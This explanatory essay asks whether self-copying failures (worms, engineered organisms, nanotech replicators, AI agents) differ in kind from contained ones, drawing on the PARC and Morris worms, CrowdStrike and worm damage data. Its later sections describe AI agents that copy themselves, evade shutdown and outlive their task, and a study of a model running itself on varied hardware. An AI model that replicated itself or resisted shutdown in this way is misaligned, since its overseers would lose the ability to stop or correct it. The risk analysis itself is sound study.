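# Why a failure that reproduces differs in kind from a contained failure

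## What a reproducing failure is, with two early computer worms as examples

A reproducing failure is a malfunction in something that makes working copies of itself, so that each copy also carries the fault. Most failures are contained, meaning that the number of faulty units does not grow unless someone makes or installs more of them. A cracked axle or a badly wired kettle can do a great deal of harm, but it does that harm in one place and does not create other faulty axles or kettles.

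People who work with things that copy themselves (computer worms, live vaccines, insect pests and, in recent experiments, AI agents) disagree about how much it matters whether a failure can reproduce. Some think a failure that reproduces is different in kind and calls for precautions that nobody would take against a contained failure such as a broken axle. Others think it is a familiar problem in a larger quantity, and that the usual remedies will work if people apply them fast enough.

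If a factory ships 100 machines with a defect, a month later there will still be 100 defective machines, or fewer if owners have repaired or scrapped some. If the maker tracks down sixty, forty are left, and there will still be forty the next week. The only harm from a slow response is what those forty machines do in the meantime.

If the same defect is in a single machine that builds two copies of itself in a day and then wears out, there are two defective machines after one day, four after two days, and 128 after a week, which is more than the factory shipped. Removing sixty out of a hundred only briefly reduces the number, because the forty that remain become eighty the next day and 160 the day after.

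A machine like this is a replicator, meaning anything that brings about copies of itself. One round of copying is a generation. The reproduction number is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before it wears out or someone removes it, which is two in this example. The doubling time is how long the population takes to double while nothing hinders it, which is one day here.

A faulty replicator does not necessarily multiply. If mechanics stop half the machines before they can copy themselves, the reproduction number falls from two to one and the population stays level. If mechanics stop three in four, it falls to a half and the line dies out, even though every machine in it was built to copy itself. A defect that breaks the copying mechanism is not passed on, so the only defects that spread are those that leave a machine able to copy itself.

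The remedies have the same names for both kinds of failure. Containment keeps the faulty thing, or all of its copies, inside a boundary, such as a building or a network with no outside link. Recall is the maker's withdrawal of units already released. Patching changes a program to remove a flaw, and with self-copying software the patch can go in the faulty copies or in the machines they could enter. Eradication permanently reduces the population to zero, after which everyone can drop the countermeasures. For the 100 factory machines, eradication is just a recall of every unit. If the recall misses one, only that machine remains faulty, but a single missed copy of the self-copying machine can bring back the whole problem.

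Computer worms are good first examples because the people who dealt with the early ones wrote careful accounts of them. A worm is a program that spreads copies of itself from computer to computer without a person's help. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) adds that a worm runs independently and passes on "a fully working version of itself". A computer virus, by contrast, has to attach itself to another program.

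### The worm at Xerox PARC

The first programs called worms were meant to be useful. In the late 1970s, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California had more than 100 small computers on one local network, most of them idle at night except for a routine memory test. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe their attempt to use the idle machines as one large computer. Their worm consisted of "segments", one per machine, and each segment stored the number of segments the worm should have. The segments sent each other regular status reports. When one stopped reporting, the others presumed it lost, and one of them found an idle machine and sent it a copy of the program. Once the worm had reached its set size, it was designed to make one new copy for each one lost, a reproduction number of exactly one.

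The two researchers had been fairly careful. A segment could get onto a machine only by sending a request that an idle machine would accept, and the worm programs contained no code for writing to a local disk.

One night the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines to test its control mechanism. In the morning they found dozens of machines crashed. When they restarted one, it ran its memory test briefly, the worm loaded its program into it, and it crashed again. Crashed machines sent no status reports, so the worm stayed below its set size and the surviving segments kept loading the program onto more machines. The rule meant to limit the worm to a few machines was now causing it to spread through the building. Nobody could tell which machines still held live segments, and some of the possible ones were in locked rooms.

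Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop because of what they call an "ill-formed but very real concern". A separate control program could send a special message to halt every running segment, whatever it was doing. They sent it, and all worm activity stopped. The message did not repair the roughly 100 machines that had crashed around the building, and someone had to walk to each one because a crashed machine could not be restarted over the network.

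Shoch and Hupp never established the cause. They guessed that one copy was corrupted on its way between machines, so that its start-up code no longer ran properly. If they were right, the accident fell between a contained failure and a reproducing one. The crashed machines copied nothing, so the failures did not keep doubling. The surviving segments caused all the damage, each sending out one useless copy after another. Even so, the number of faulty machines rose all night without anyone installing anything.

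A less dramatic fault in the same experiments fits the definition better. A worm might have two segments at opposite ends of a cable. If someone disconnects the cable in the middle for a while, each segment stops receiving messages from the other, treats it as lost and starts a replacement. When the cable is reconnected, there are two worms of two segments instead of one. The program is not corrupted and every copy works. The flaw is in the rule for counting segments, which treats a segment as lost when its messages stop, and every new copy carries that rule.

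Shoch and Hupp dealt with such problems by having the segments exchange more information and check it more strictly. A segment that kept missing reports from the others was programmed to treat itself as the source of the trouble and shut down. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew past set limits. (Earlier, on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, a program named Reaper had moved from machine to machine logging out copies of Creeper, an earlier travelling program.) After the test period, the PARC worms ran without trouble until their makers stopped them, and one ran for over a month.

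### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet. The Internet then linked about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities, government laboratories and military sites. The worm got into machines through flaws in widely used software and through weak passwords, and it could run on only two makes of computer. The harm came from the number of copies. Spafford, who studied the reconstructed code, found nothing in it that would explicitly damage a system.

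Morris had foreseen that problem and tried to prevent it. The clearest account of his attempt is in *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his criminal conviction. He wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting notice, and several copies on one computer would slow the computer down and reveal the worm. The worm therefore checked whether each computer was already running a copy, and was supposed to go no further if the computer reported one. But Morris worried that system managers would protect their machines by programming them to report a copy falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He also expected copies to disappear whenever someone shut a computer down, which typically happened every week or two.

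He had badly underestimated how often the worm would check any one machine for an existing copy. A single computer in the physics department at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts at entry in seven and a half hours, all from machines at Cornell. If every attempt had found a copy already running, the one-in-seven rule would have left about thirty extra copies on that computer in that time, while the shutdowns that would clear them came only every week or two. At the University of Utah, the load on the machine linking the campus to the network, normally below 10 on the standard measure at that hour, reached 100. Princeton's main computer crashed at a load of 68.

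The check had other faults besides its setting. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by two members of the MIT team that took the program apart, lists several timing errors. If a few copies arrived on a clean machine within seconds of each other, most of them escaped the check permanently. A slow machine could also fail to answer a new copy in time, and then that copy stayed. Each extra copy slowed the machine further, which made later copies more likely to stay. Even a copy that lost the check kept running until it had worked through a long list of other tasks. A computer with many copies on it also attacked other computers faster, because the copies tended to pick different targets.

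Spafford describes the one-in-seven rule slightly differently from the court. He says one copy in seven never ran the check at all, and he thinks this was probably the main cause of the overloading. On either account, the mistake was a single badly chosen number. Morris could have corrected it in a minute if the program had been running on one computer. But by the time he learned of the mistake, the number was in every copy, and the copies were on machines all over the country that he had no right to enter.

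The overload also led to the worm's discovery. Eichin and Rochlis regard the faulty check as critical to the worm's eventual "failure", because people noticed the slow machines and looked for the cause. A better-tuned worm might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Nobody officially counted the computers the worm entered. The usual figure is 6,000. *Computer Security*, a report by the US General Accounting Office (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), traces it to an estimate that 10 percent of MIT's machines had the worm, which the press then applied to the whole Internet. The MIT team's own chronology, in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, calls the 10 percent "a pure guess", offered to a television crew on the Thursday evening. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford first estimated under 5 percent, or fewer than 3,000 machines, and later, in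 *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, 3,000 to 6,000. The evidence doesn't support a figure much more precise than a few thousand.

Most sites took two days to clear the worm, and clearing it everywhere took about a month. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT had captured copies by early Thursday morning, and just before six Berkeley sent out a first patch, which closed one of the worm's several ways in. That afternoon, staff at Purdue University found that the worm had reinfected patched machines. The MIT Statistics Center had spent the morning trying to clear its computers but failed because they kept reinfecting one another. Removing copies was no use until every way in was closed, because cleared machines could be infected again.

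The repairs also had to travel over the network that the worm was clogging. Many sites stopped the worm by disconnecting from the network, but others only switched off their mail, which didn't stop it. Eichin and Rochlis call switching off mail a serious mistake, because news of the fixes travelled by mail, and some critical messages arrived as much as twenty hours late. Once Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and an anonymous warning with instructions went out at 3:34 on Thursday morning, but it took more than a day to get through. According to Hoy and colleagues, no organisation was in charge of the Internet as a whole, and users who found the worm did not know whom to tell.

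Berkeley had posted patches for the main software flaws by late Thursday, but many sites did not receive them until Friday. By Friday evening the worm was gone from most places, and traffic was close to normal by the following Tuesday. Dealing with the worm cost from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Some copies kept running, and monitors recorded their last attempt to enter another machine in early December.

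### One off switch, and none

Shoch and Hupp stopped their runaway worm with a single message. This worked because they had built a stop command into the program beforehand, and because the fault, whatever it was, had not damaged the code that carried out the command. It also helped that the message could reach every copy over the network and that one laboratory ran all the machines.

Morris's program, as Spafford points out, had no mechanism to halt its spread. The closest thing was its check for existing copies, which Morris deliberately weakened because other people could have stopped the worm by faking the answer. After releasing the worm, Morris, like everyone else, could only post instructions and hope that people received them. A loose network of volunteers still brought the worm under control, clearing it from most sites in two days.

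Whether failures like these differ in kind from a broken axle, or only in size, depends on four questions. The first is whether the copies keep multiplying or soon run out of room, as the PARC worm did at about a hundred machines. The second is whether recall and patching can still catch up with copies that nobody has listed. The third is how hard it is to remove the last few copies, which in 1988 took weeks longer to eradicate than the rest. The fourth is whether the copies undergo natural selection, a change in the make-up of the population because inherited differences affect how many copies each variant leaves. Neither worm underwent selection, because Morris's copies all ran the same program, and if a copy at PARC did change in transit, the changed version left no working descendants.

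## The case that reproduction makes a failure different in kind

Most people who think a reproducing failure is different in kind explain why by comparing it with something nuclear, usually a bomb. Since a nuclear bomb can do far more damage than any computer worm has done, their argument must rest on what happens after the first day, and on what anyone can still do about it, rather than on how much harm the failure does that day.

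### From gene splicing to robots

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff made the comparison in 1976, in a letter to the journal *Science* called "On the Dangers of Genetic Meddling". Biologists had recently learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and the US National Institutes of Health was writing safety guidelines. Much of the work used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Chargaff thought this was the worst possible choice. Other scientists assured him that researchers would use secure laboratories and weakened strains that could not live in the intestine. He expected the bacteria to get out anyway, and he suspected that even a weakened strain could pass its new genes to ordinary bacteria.

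Chargaff's main argument was that a society can stop splitting the atom or using aerosols, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". He knew that splitting the atom also leaves something behind, and he worried about nuclear waste in the same letter. But the waste stops piling up once the reactors close, whereas a living cell with foreign DNA in it could go on reproducing after every laboratory had shut. Stopping, which is open to the maker of almost any dangerous product, would no longer be enough, so Chargaff wanted the precautions to come first. He proposed a ban on using bacteria that naturally live in people, and he wanted all the research moved eventually to a single site.

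Chargaff assumed that the new cell would thrive. He wrote that it would outlive his readers and their grandchildren, which is true only if each cell leaves at least one successor on average outside the laboratory. An engineered strain that leaves fewer disappears without anyone having to recall it. In his letter, Chargaff did not estimate whether the cell would reproduce that well, and complained only that nobody could be sure.

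In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described tough artificial "bacteria" that eat almost anything, blow about like pollen and turn all living matter to dust within days. He thought such replicators could easily be too tough, too small and too fast to stop, at least if nobody had prepared for them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, quotes the passage. Drexler pointed out that devastating the Earth with bombs would take great quantities of exotic hardware and rare isotopes, while replicators could do it from one speck of ordinary matter, and he supported this with a calculation of how fast they would double. More destruction requires more bombs because each holds a fixed amount of explosive, whereas a replicator makes copies of itself from whatever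 material is around it.

Bill Joy, a founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that one bot can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He was worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which he thought shared the "amplifying factor" of self-replication. He also worried about how many people would be able to make the first copy. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected the new technologies to require little more than knowledge, so a few people could cause an accident as large as those that once only states could cause.

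Joy had spent much of his career on computer networks, and he admitted that runaway copying there had been a nuisance that at worst disabled a machine or brought down a network. He thought the serious danger would come when things started copying themselves in the physical world. That is a large concession, because copying multiplies whatever harm one copy does. If one copy does very little, even a great many may be no worse than the Morris worm.

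### Harm that stays put and harm that spreads

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give the most formal version of the view. They divide potential harms into those that stay local and those that propagate and cause widespread, irreversible damage. For local harm, they accept the usual methods of studying past accidents, weighing costs against benefits and repairing what breaks, because the damage from a miscalculation is limited. Where harm could spread through a whole system and cause "ruin", a loss from which the system can't recover, they would forbid the action until its backers had shown with near certainty that it was safe.

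One of their arguments for this strictness is that even a small risk of ruin accumulates with repetition. If each action has a probability *p* of causing ruin, the chance of getting through *n* actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is. At odds of one in ten thousand, the chance of ruin passes one half after about 7,000 actions and is above 99 percent after 50,000. Someone can recover from an ordinary loss at those odds before the next one, but not from ruin.

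Their other argument measures harm as the total destruction over time, so permanent destruction counts as infinite. Any chance of it, however small, then outweighs every finite benefit. This seems to prove too much, because a minute chance that *refusing* a new crop leads to an irreversible famine would give both choices infinite expected harm. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero because life has survived countless natural variations of the same sort. The argument from repetition is stronger because it doesn't rely on infinite harm.

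"The Precautionary Principle", a paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, contrasts nuclear energy with genetically modified crops. A reactor accident can be terrible, but the damage has limits that engineers have studied, so they would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis and worry only about large amounts. They consider genetically modified crops a systemic risk "even in small amounts", because the plants can spread uncontrolled and breed with wild relatives, and nobody can then separate the two. The Parrott Lab at the University of Georgia disputes this, saying that the paper ignores biological realities and that its mathematics has little to do with biology. If the lab is right, the crops belong with the local harms, but the distinction between local and spreading harm still holds.

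Some harms spread without anything reproducing, though, and not everything that reproduces threatens ruin. Taleb and colleagues also count the 2008 financial crash as a harm that propagated, although no faulty object was copying itself. They think analysts can often establish whether harm *could* spread by looking at how the parts of a system are connected, even when nobody can predict what the harm would be. For a maker who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a product, whether harm could spread may be the only question they can answer.

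### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but it can be put together from what they wrote:

1. The final harm no longer depends on the size of the first mistake.
2. The maker loses the means of repair.
3. Success now means zero copies.
4. The copies may change.

On this argument, a reproducing failure differs in kind from a contained one, and precautions have to come before release because nobody can count on fixing the failure later.

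When a failure can reproduce, the size of the first mistake matters little. Drexler's speck and Joy's single bot both illustrate this, and Taleb and colleagues make much the same point when they object to small amounts. A factory that ships ten defective machines instead of a hundred does about a tenth of the harm. But if the machines double daily, starting with ten instead of a hundred only delays their growth by a little over three days. The final number depends on how far they can spread and on who stops them.

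The loss of the ability to repair a failure is mainly Chargaff's point. Drexler's unstoppable replicators are an example, and so are the crossbred plants that nobody can separate. A manufacturer can use its sales records to contact customers, but nobody has records of copies that made themselves. Even a complete list of the copies might not help if they are on other people's property, as most of Morris's were.

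Nobody in the group quite says that success means leaving zero copies, but it follows from the rest of what they say. A recall that reaches 99 percent of the units nearly fixes a contained failure, but it only briefly sets back copies that keep doubling.

The point that the copies may change comes mostly from Joy. He cited bacteria that had become resistant to antibiotics and mosquitoes that had become resistant to the insecticide DDT, and he expected engineers to start building things that replicate and evolve. Chargaff also touched on the idea in a textbook remark that gene exchange in the gut might occasionally turn harmless bacteria into dangerous ones. Taleb and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that natural selection mainly protects against harm, because harmful variants usually die out locally before they spread far, and that engineered crops are dangerous because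 farmers plant them over huge areas before selection has had time to act on them.

### Two things "in kind" can mean

A difference in kind can mean that some quantity has crossed a threshold past which things behave differently, as water does at its boiling point. For a replicator, the threshold is a reproduction number (R) of one. Below it, a single faulty copy leads on average to 1/(1 − R) copies in total, including itself, before the line dies out. That is two copies if R is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. The formula fails when R reaches one, and above one the expected total keeps growing until the copies run out of room or somebody intervenes. A small rise in R, from 0.95 to 1.05, can turn an outbreak of about twenty copies into one that fills every place it can reach.

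Drexler and Joy must have meant more than crossing this threshold, because a nuclear bomb crosses it too. Inside the bomb, each atom split by a neutron releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. The multiplication ends within about a millionth of a second because the core blows itself apart, and nothing outside the bomb can sustain the reaction.

People may also mean, as Chargaff did, that a remedy which used to exist has gone. One test is whether more of the same effort would help. A recall that has found sixty of a hundred machines can find more if the maker spends more on it. But once the copies are unlisted and out of the maker's hands, sending more letters to customers achieves nothing.

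Crossing the threshold and losing the remedy don't always happen together. Bacteria in a sealed flask may be well past the threshold, but a technician can still sterilise the flask. The PARC worm kept crashing more machines through the night, but the researchers stopped it with one message in the morning. A manufacturer can't recall its landmines, and clearing them can take decades, but they don't multiply, so each one removed leaves fewer to clear. The claim of a difference in kind is strongest when a failure has crossed the threshold and can no longer be remedied.

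### Why extra copies are no backup

Engineers often protect a system by adding spare parts. If three pumps each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million. But if the pumps share a design flaw, and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of the conditions that trigger it, the chance that all three fail together is one in a hundred, and adding more pumps of the same design would not reduce it.

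Copies of a faulty replicator share its flaw, as the pumps shared theirs. The PARC worm, for example, used copying as a kind of backup. Replacing lost segments protected the worm against the loss of any one machine, but not against the flawed rule for counting segments, because every replacement carried the same rule.

Taleb and colleagues point out that independent shocks tend to average out, while linked ones can reinforce each other. Their example is the Irish potato famine, in which reliance on a single crop left the food supply vulnerable to one disease. AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, raise a similar worry. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents belonging to different organisations may all rely on the same few models, and that no organisation can check the extent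 of this on the open internet.

A shared defect doesn't require reproduction, since the hundred machines from the factory had one too. Sameness can also help the people cleaning up. One message stopped every PARC segment, and the programmers who took the Morris worm apart had only one program to understand. So the shared fault is a supporting point at best. It does mean that a growing population won't contain sound copies to rely on, so each new copy only adds to the harm.

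### The claim in recent writing on AI

Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, apply the argument to AI systems that can copy themselves to new computers, earn the money to pay for them and get round obstacles without human help. They say that other dangerous abilities amplify existing risks but that this one "fundamentally changes the game". They give the same reason as Chargaff. An AI system's operators can normally monitor the requests sent to it or turn off its servers, but neither works on copies running elsewhere. Grey and Segerie also expect selection among the copies to favour those hardest to remove, and they describe a "point of no return" after which people could not regain control.

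The same chapter calls AI-enabled biological weapons a "qualitatively different threat class". Grey and Segerie give two reasons. The stronger is that a pathogen replicates and can spread around the world. The other is that developing a new virus might cost about $100,000 and a vaccine against it more than $1 billion. That ten-thousandfold gap is alarming, but it is a difference of degree, and it would be just as alarming for a weapon that didn't replicate.

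In their August 2026 framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort deployments of AI agents into three tiers. In the simplest, one organisation governs all the agents; in the next, several organisations agree on common rules; and in the last, agents work on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. They place an agent that can duplicate itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown in the last tier, and call this a failure "with no analogue at earlier tiers". The result could be a population of agents that outlives its original task and runs without anyone's permission, and no authority could enforce a shutdown.

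A few lines later, however, they describe the same failure as a problem from the simplest tier at a larger scale. Inside a single organisation, an agent may start helper agents that nobody authorised, and some of these may keep running after the organisation believes it has switched them off. The two statements can both be true if the comparison with the simplest tier is about the malfunction, which is the same inside an organisation and on the open internet, and the claim that the failure has no analogue is about the lack of a remedy. Someone inside an organisation has the right and usually the means to find the stray agents and stop them, but no one does on the open internet.

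The controls that Reid and colleagues suggest fit this reading. They recommend limits on spending, computing resources and the number of agents, and suggest using models that are not capable enough to replicate. An organisation has to set all of these up while the agent is still under its control. Reid and colleagues also admit that most organisations couldn't work out for themselves how capable is too capable, and they leave that to the leading AI companies and safety researchers.

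### How much of the argument the conclusion needs

The argument holds even if the copies never change. The copies of the Morris worm never changed, and they were still hard to remove. Change would add a more specific problem, because a remedy that had been working could stop working.

The need to reach zero copies also follows from growth, so it isn't really a separate premise. If the reproduction number is still above one when people drop their countermeasures, any surviving copy can restart the spread. If it has fallen below one for good, perhaps because everyone has patched their machines, the last few copies will die out even if nobody finds them.

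This leaves growth from a small beginning and the loss of repair, and the conclusion depends on both. With growth alone, the maker can still fix the faulty units, though the job is large and expensive. With the loss of repair alone, slow work can still reduce the number of faulty units, as it does when people clear a minefield. When both are present, the number rises by itself and nobody has a way to bring it down, so a slow response can mean losing the chance to respond at all. That is a good reason to spend more on prevention than the size of the first mistake would seem to justify.

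Both conditions depend on the faulty thing's surroundings as well as on the thing itself, which Chargaff and Drexler tended to overlook. A worm's reproduction number can fall from above one to below one once the computers on a network are patched, and an AI agent that is easy to switch off inside a company may be impossible to switch off outside it. Both conditions can also stop holding, as they did for the Morris worm within about two days.

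## The case that the difference is one of degree

People who think a reproducing failure differs from a contained one only in degree can accept most of what Chargaff and Joy said about copying, including that copies multiply and that a slow response allows more damage. But they point out that a failure can reach millions of machines without copying itself, and that people have dealt with self-copying failures for decades. Some of them add that the most frightening replicators are ones nobody has a reason to build. Each of these arguments has its own weak point.

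### Scale without copying

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Falcon loads early when Windows starts and works deep inside the system, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

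The mistake was about as small as Morris's. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file made Falcon check a twenty-first item of information when it had only twenty. Falcon tried to read the missing item, and Windows crashed. The company's tests had missed the problem because every test case accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so Falcon never had to read it.

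The file crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Television stations went off the air, airlines delayed flights and hospitals cancelled appointments. NotPetya, perhaps the most expensive worm ever, infected about 670,000 computers, less than a tenth as many. To reach 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes, a worm starting from one machine would have to double 23 times, or once every three and a half minutes.

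CrowdStrike's file reached so many machines without copying itself, because their owners had set them to accept the company's files automatically. So if replicators are worrying because of how many machines they can reach, automatic updates are just as worrying.

The repair was slow too. A crashed computer couldn't download a corrected file, so each machine had to be started in Windows' safe mode and the faulty file deleted, GeekWire reported. Technicians had to do this by hand unless they could automate it, much as the researchers at Xerox PARC had to walk to each crashed machine. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of Windows machines running Falcon that were online had passed 97 percent of its pre-update level by 24 July and reached about 99 percent by 29 July. The remaining gap was within the normal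 variation from week to week.

The reply is that withdrawing the file stopped new cases at once. Computers that came online after 05:27 were unaffected, so from then on the number of crashed machines could only fall. A crashed laptop left unfixed for a month did no harm to any other laptop, whereas the computers at MIT in 1988 kept reinfecting one another.

CrowdStrike's main change after the outage also relies on a bad file not spreading by itself. The company now sends each new file to a small group of machines first, and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a bad file to the first group. A small trial gives much less protection against something that copies itself, because starting with fewer copies only delays the growth. The outage is good evidence that a contained failure can be enormous, but it doesn't address Chargaff's worry about losing the ability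 to stop.

### Worms that people have already dealt with

Self-copying failures have long been common. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research institute GovAI, reviews 17 major worm attacks from 1998 to 2023. The list comes from the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, who included worms that affected a significant number of companies and caused more than $800 million in damage according to at least one public source. The counts of infected computers are rough.

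| Worm | Year | Computers infected | Damaged or encrypted data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | 1999 | 100,000 | No |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | 50 million | Yes |
| Klez | 2001 | 7 million | No |
| Code Red | 2001 | 360,000 | No |
| Nimda | 2001 | over 1.3 million | No |
| SirCam | 2001 | 2.3 million | Yes |
| SoBig | 2003 | over 1 million | No |
| SQL Slammer | 2003 | over 75,000 | No |
| Swen | 2003 | 1.5 million | No |
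| Mimail | 2003 | 21,000 | No |
| Yaha | 2003 | unknown | No |
| MyDoom | 2004 | 500,000 | No |
| Sasser | 2004 | 500,000 to 1 million | No |
| Storm Worm | 2007 | 1 to 50 million | No |
| Conficker | 2008 | 10 million | No |
| WannaCry | 2017 | 230,000 | Yes |
| NotPetya | 2017 | 670,000 | Yes |

Thirteen of the 17 came before 2005. Halstead and Righetti think the decline since then is real and that better security explains it. Most early worms travelled by email, and mail filters blocked that route. Microsoft began issuing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly because of worms, and made patching the default on Windows XP a year later. The share of users with up-to-date machines rose from 5 to 90 percent. Writing a successful worm also became much harder. ILOVEYOU took one person an estimated two weeks, while Halstead and Righetti think each of the 2017 worms took at least a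 year's work by people as skilled as a state's hackers.

Nobody knows what the early worms cost. Johansmeyer lists $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom, but neither he nor Halstead and Righetti believe those figures. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. The evidence for the 2017 worms is better. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, at $3 billion to $10 billion, and the damage from WannaCry at $1 billion to $4 billion. The most careful study of NotPetya adds $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms to $7.3 billion in lost revenue further down their supply chains. That total may be too high, because rival firms probably picked up some of the lost business, or too low, because it leaves out Ukrainian companies, and three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine.

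Halstead and Righetti also estimate that the worst plausible versions of the 2017 worms could have done damage approaching $100 billion, or about an eighth of one percent of world output that year. They doubt the damage would have gone much higher, partly because it grows more slowly than the number of infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to close for the day, so losing the rest adds less damage. Once someone works out how to clean one machine, everyone else can use the same method.

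Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects AI to fit the same pattern. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, published in October 2026, he compares AI worms with Mirai, a program that hijacked home routers and internet cameras. In 2016, criminals used the hijacked devices to knock Amazon, Reddit and many other sites offline for users across the United States and parts of Europe. Mirai already ran on many types of device, but a person had to adapt it to each new type of chip. Bailey thinks AI will take over that work. "It's not going to do new stuff," he says, but it will "change the economics between attackers and defenders". He expects the familiar defences of patches, good passwords and isolating devices from one another to keep working.

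The security expert Bruce Schneier takes a similar view in Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. He says hackers already break into household appliances and AI will let them do it faster and on a larger scale. He also argues that people could stop a runaway AI, because they can switch off the equipment it runs on.

The main objection to arguing from this record is that past worms couldn't work out how to run on unfamiliar machines. Morris's worm could run on only two makes of computer. A worm's author generally fixed its range of possible victims before release, and after that the range could only shrink as people patched. In work done at the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*) report that a small AI model got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware.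 A worm with that ability could add to its range of victims as it spread. Halstead and Righetti deliberately leave such worms out of their estimates, which cover only worms that can't rewrite themselves after release.

Bailey could fairly answer that Mirai's range grew as well, because people kept adapting it. But the malware stops reaching new kinds of device once those people lose interest or the police arrest them. If the worm does the adapting, arresting its author no longer helps. Losing that remedy would be a difference in kind in the stronger of the two senses. The loss would matter less if most devices were well defended, since a worm that can run on a device can't necessarily get into it. But as Schneier himself points out, owners can't patch many cheap devices and can only throw them away.

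The fall in worm attacks is also not very reassuring, because it depended on worms being hard to write. The two attacks in 2017 came soon after someone leaked hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Halstead and Righetti asked about twenty security experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to make tools as good as those. The typical respondent thought the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 would roughly triple, which would be a serious increase but still a difference of degree. The sample was small, and the survey took place before AI models' hacking abilities improved sharply in 2026.

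### A replicator that nobody needs to build

By 2004 Drexler was trying to calm the fears that *Engines of Creation* had started. That year he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper called "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of "grey goo", the popular name for runaway replicators, had hindered rational debate. The paper's message, he wrote, was that systems that don't replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things from molecules.

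One molecular machine can build only a tiny amount, so making anything of useful size takes a vast number of them. Drexler originally chose the obvious way to get that many, which was to design a machine that copied itself. But a free-living replicator has to find raw materials and break them down, power itself, move about and hold a complete set of instructions, none of which makes it better at manufacturing.

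Phoenix and Drexler proposed putting the machinery inside a factory about the size of a desktop printer. Simple robot arms, fixed in place, would assemble products from purified chemicals. An arm removed from the factory would be as useless as a light bulb out of its socket. The factory could still make a second factory, so production could grow exponentially, but somebody would have to order each new factory and supply the materials for it. A fault in such a factory would be a contained failure, even if the factory made another factory with the same fault.

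On this view, runaway replicators wouldn't arise by accident from ordinary manufacturing. Phoenix and Drexler conceded that the laws of physics allow them and that someone could build one on purpose, though it would be difficult and bring little gain. They wanted a ban on building anything of the kind. They were more worried that people would use the factories to make huge quantities of ordinary weapons, which wouldn't need to copy themselves to start an arms race or a war.

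Their argument is convincing for machines that engineers design from scratch, because someone has to add the ability to copy. It is less convincing for bacteria, which copy themselves whether or not the engineer wants them to, or for software, which any computer can copy. Someone who writes a worm wants it to spread, so pointing out a safer design won't help. AI models that anyone can download raise the same problem. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that tests AI models, told Engadget that nobody has found a robust way to stop such a model from acting as a worm, because users can easily remove its safeguards.

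Anyone who supports a ban also concedes part of the case for a difference in kind. No one suggests outlawing a type of axle because it might crack, since replacing the cracked ones is enough. Phoenix and Drexler thought a runaway replicator was unlikely, but they didn't treat it as something to fix afterwards.

John Seely Brown, a former director of Xerox PARC, and Paul Duguid put less weight on what engineers choose to build. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a reply to Joy, they argue that anything that replicates depends on its surroundings, which people can change. Societies have limited the spread of disease by encouraging hand-washing, discouraging spitting and requiring doctors to report infections. Computer users have security software and rules of conduct, and can disconnect as a last resort. The networks that carry a computer virus also carry the cure, and help people working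 on a cure find each other.

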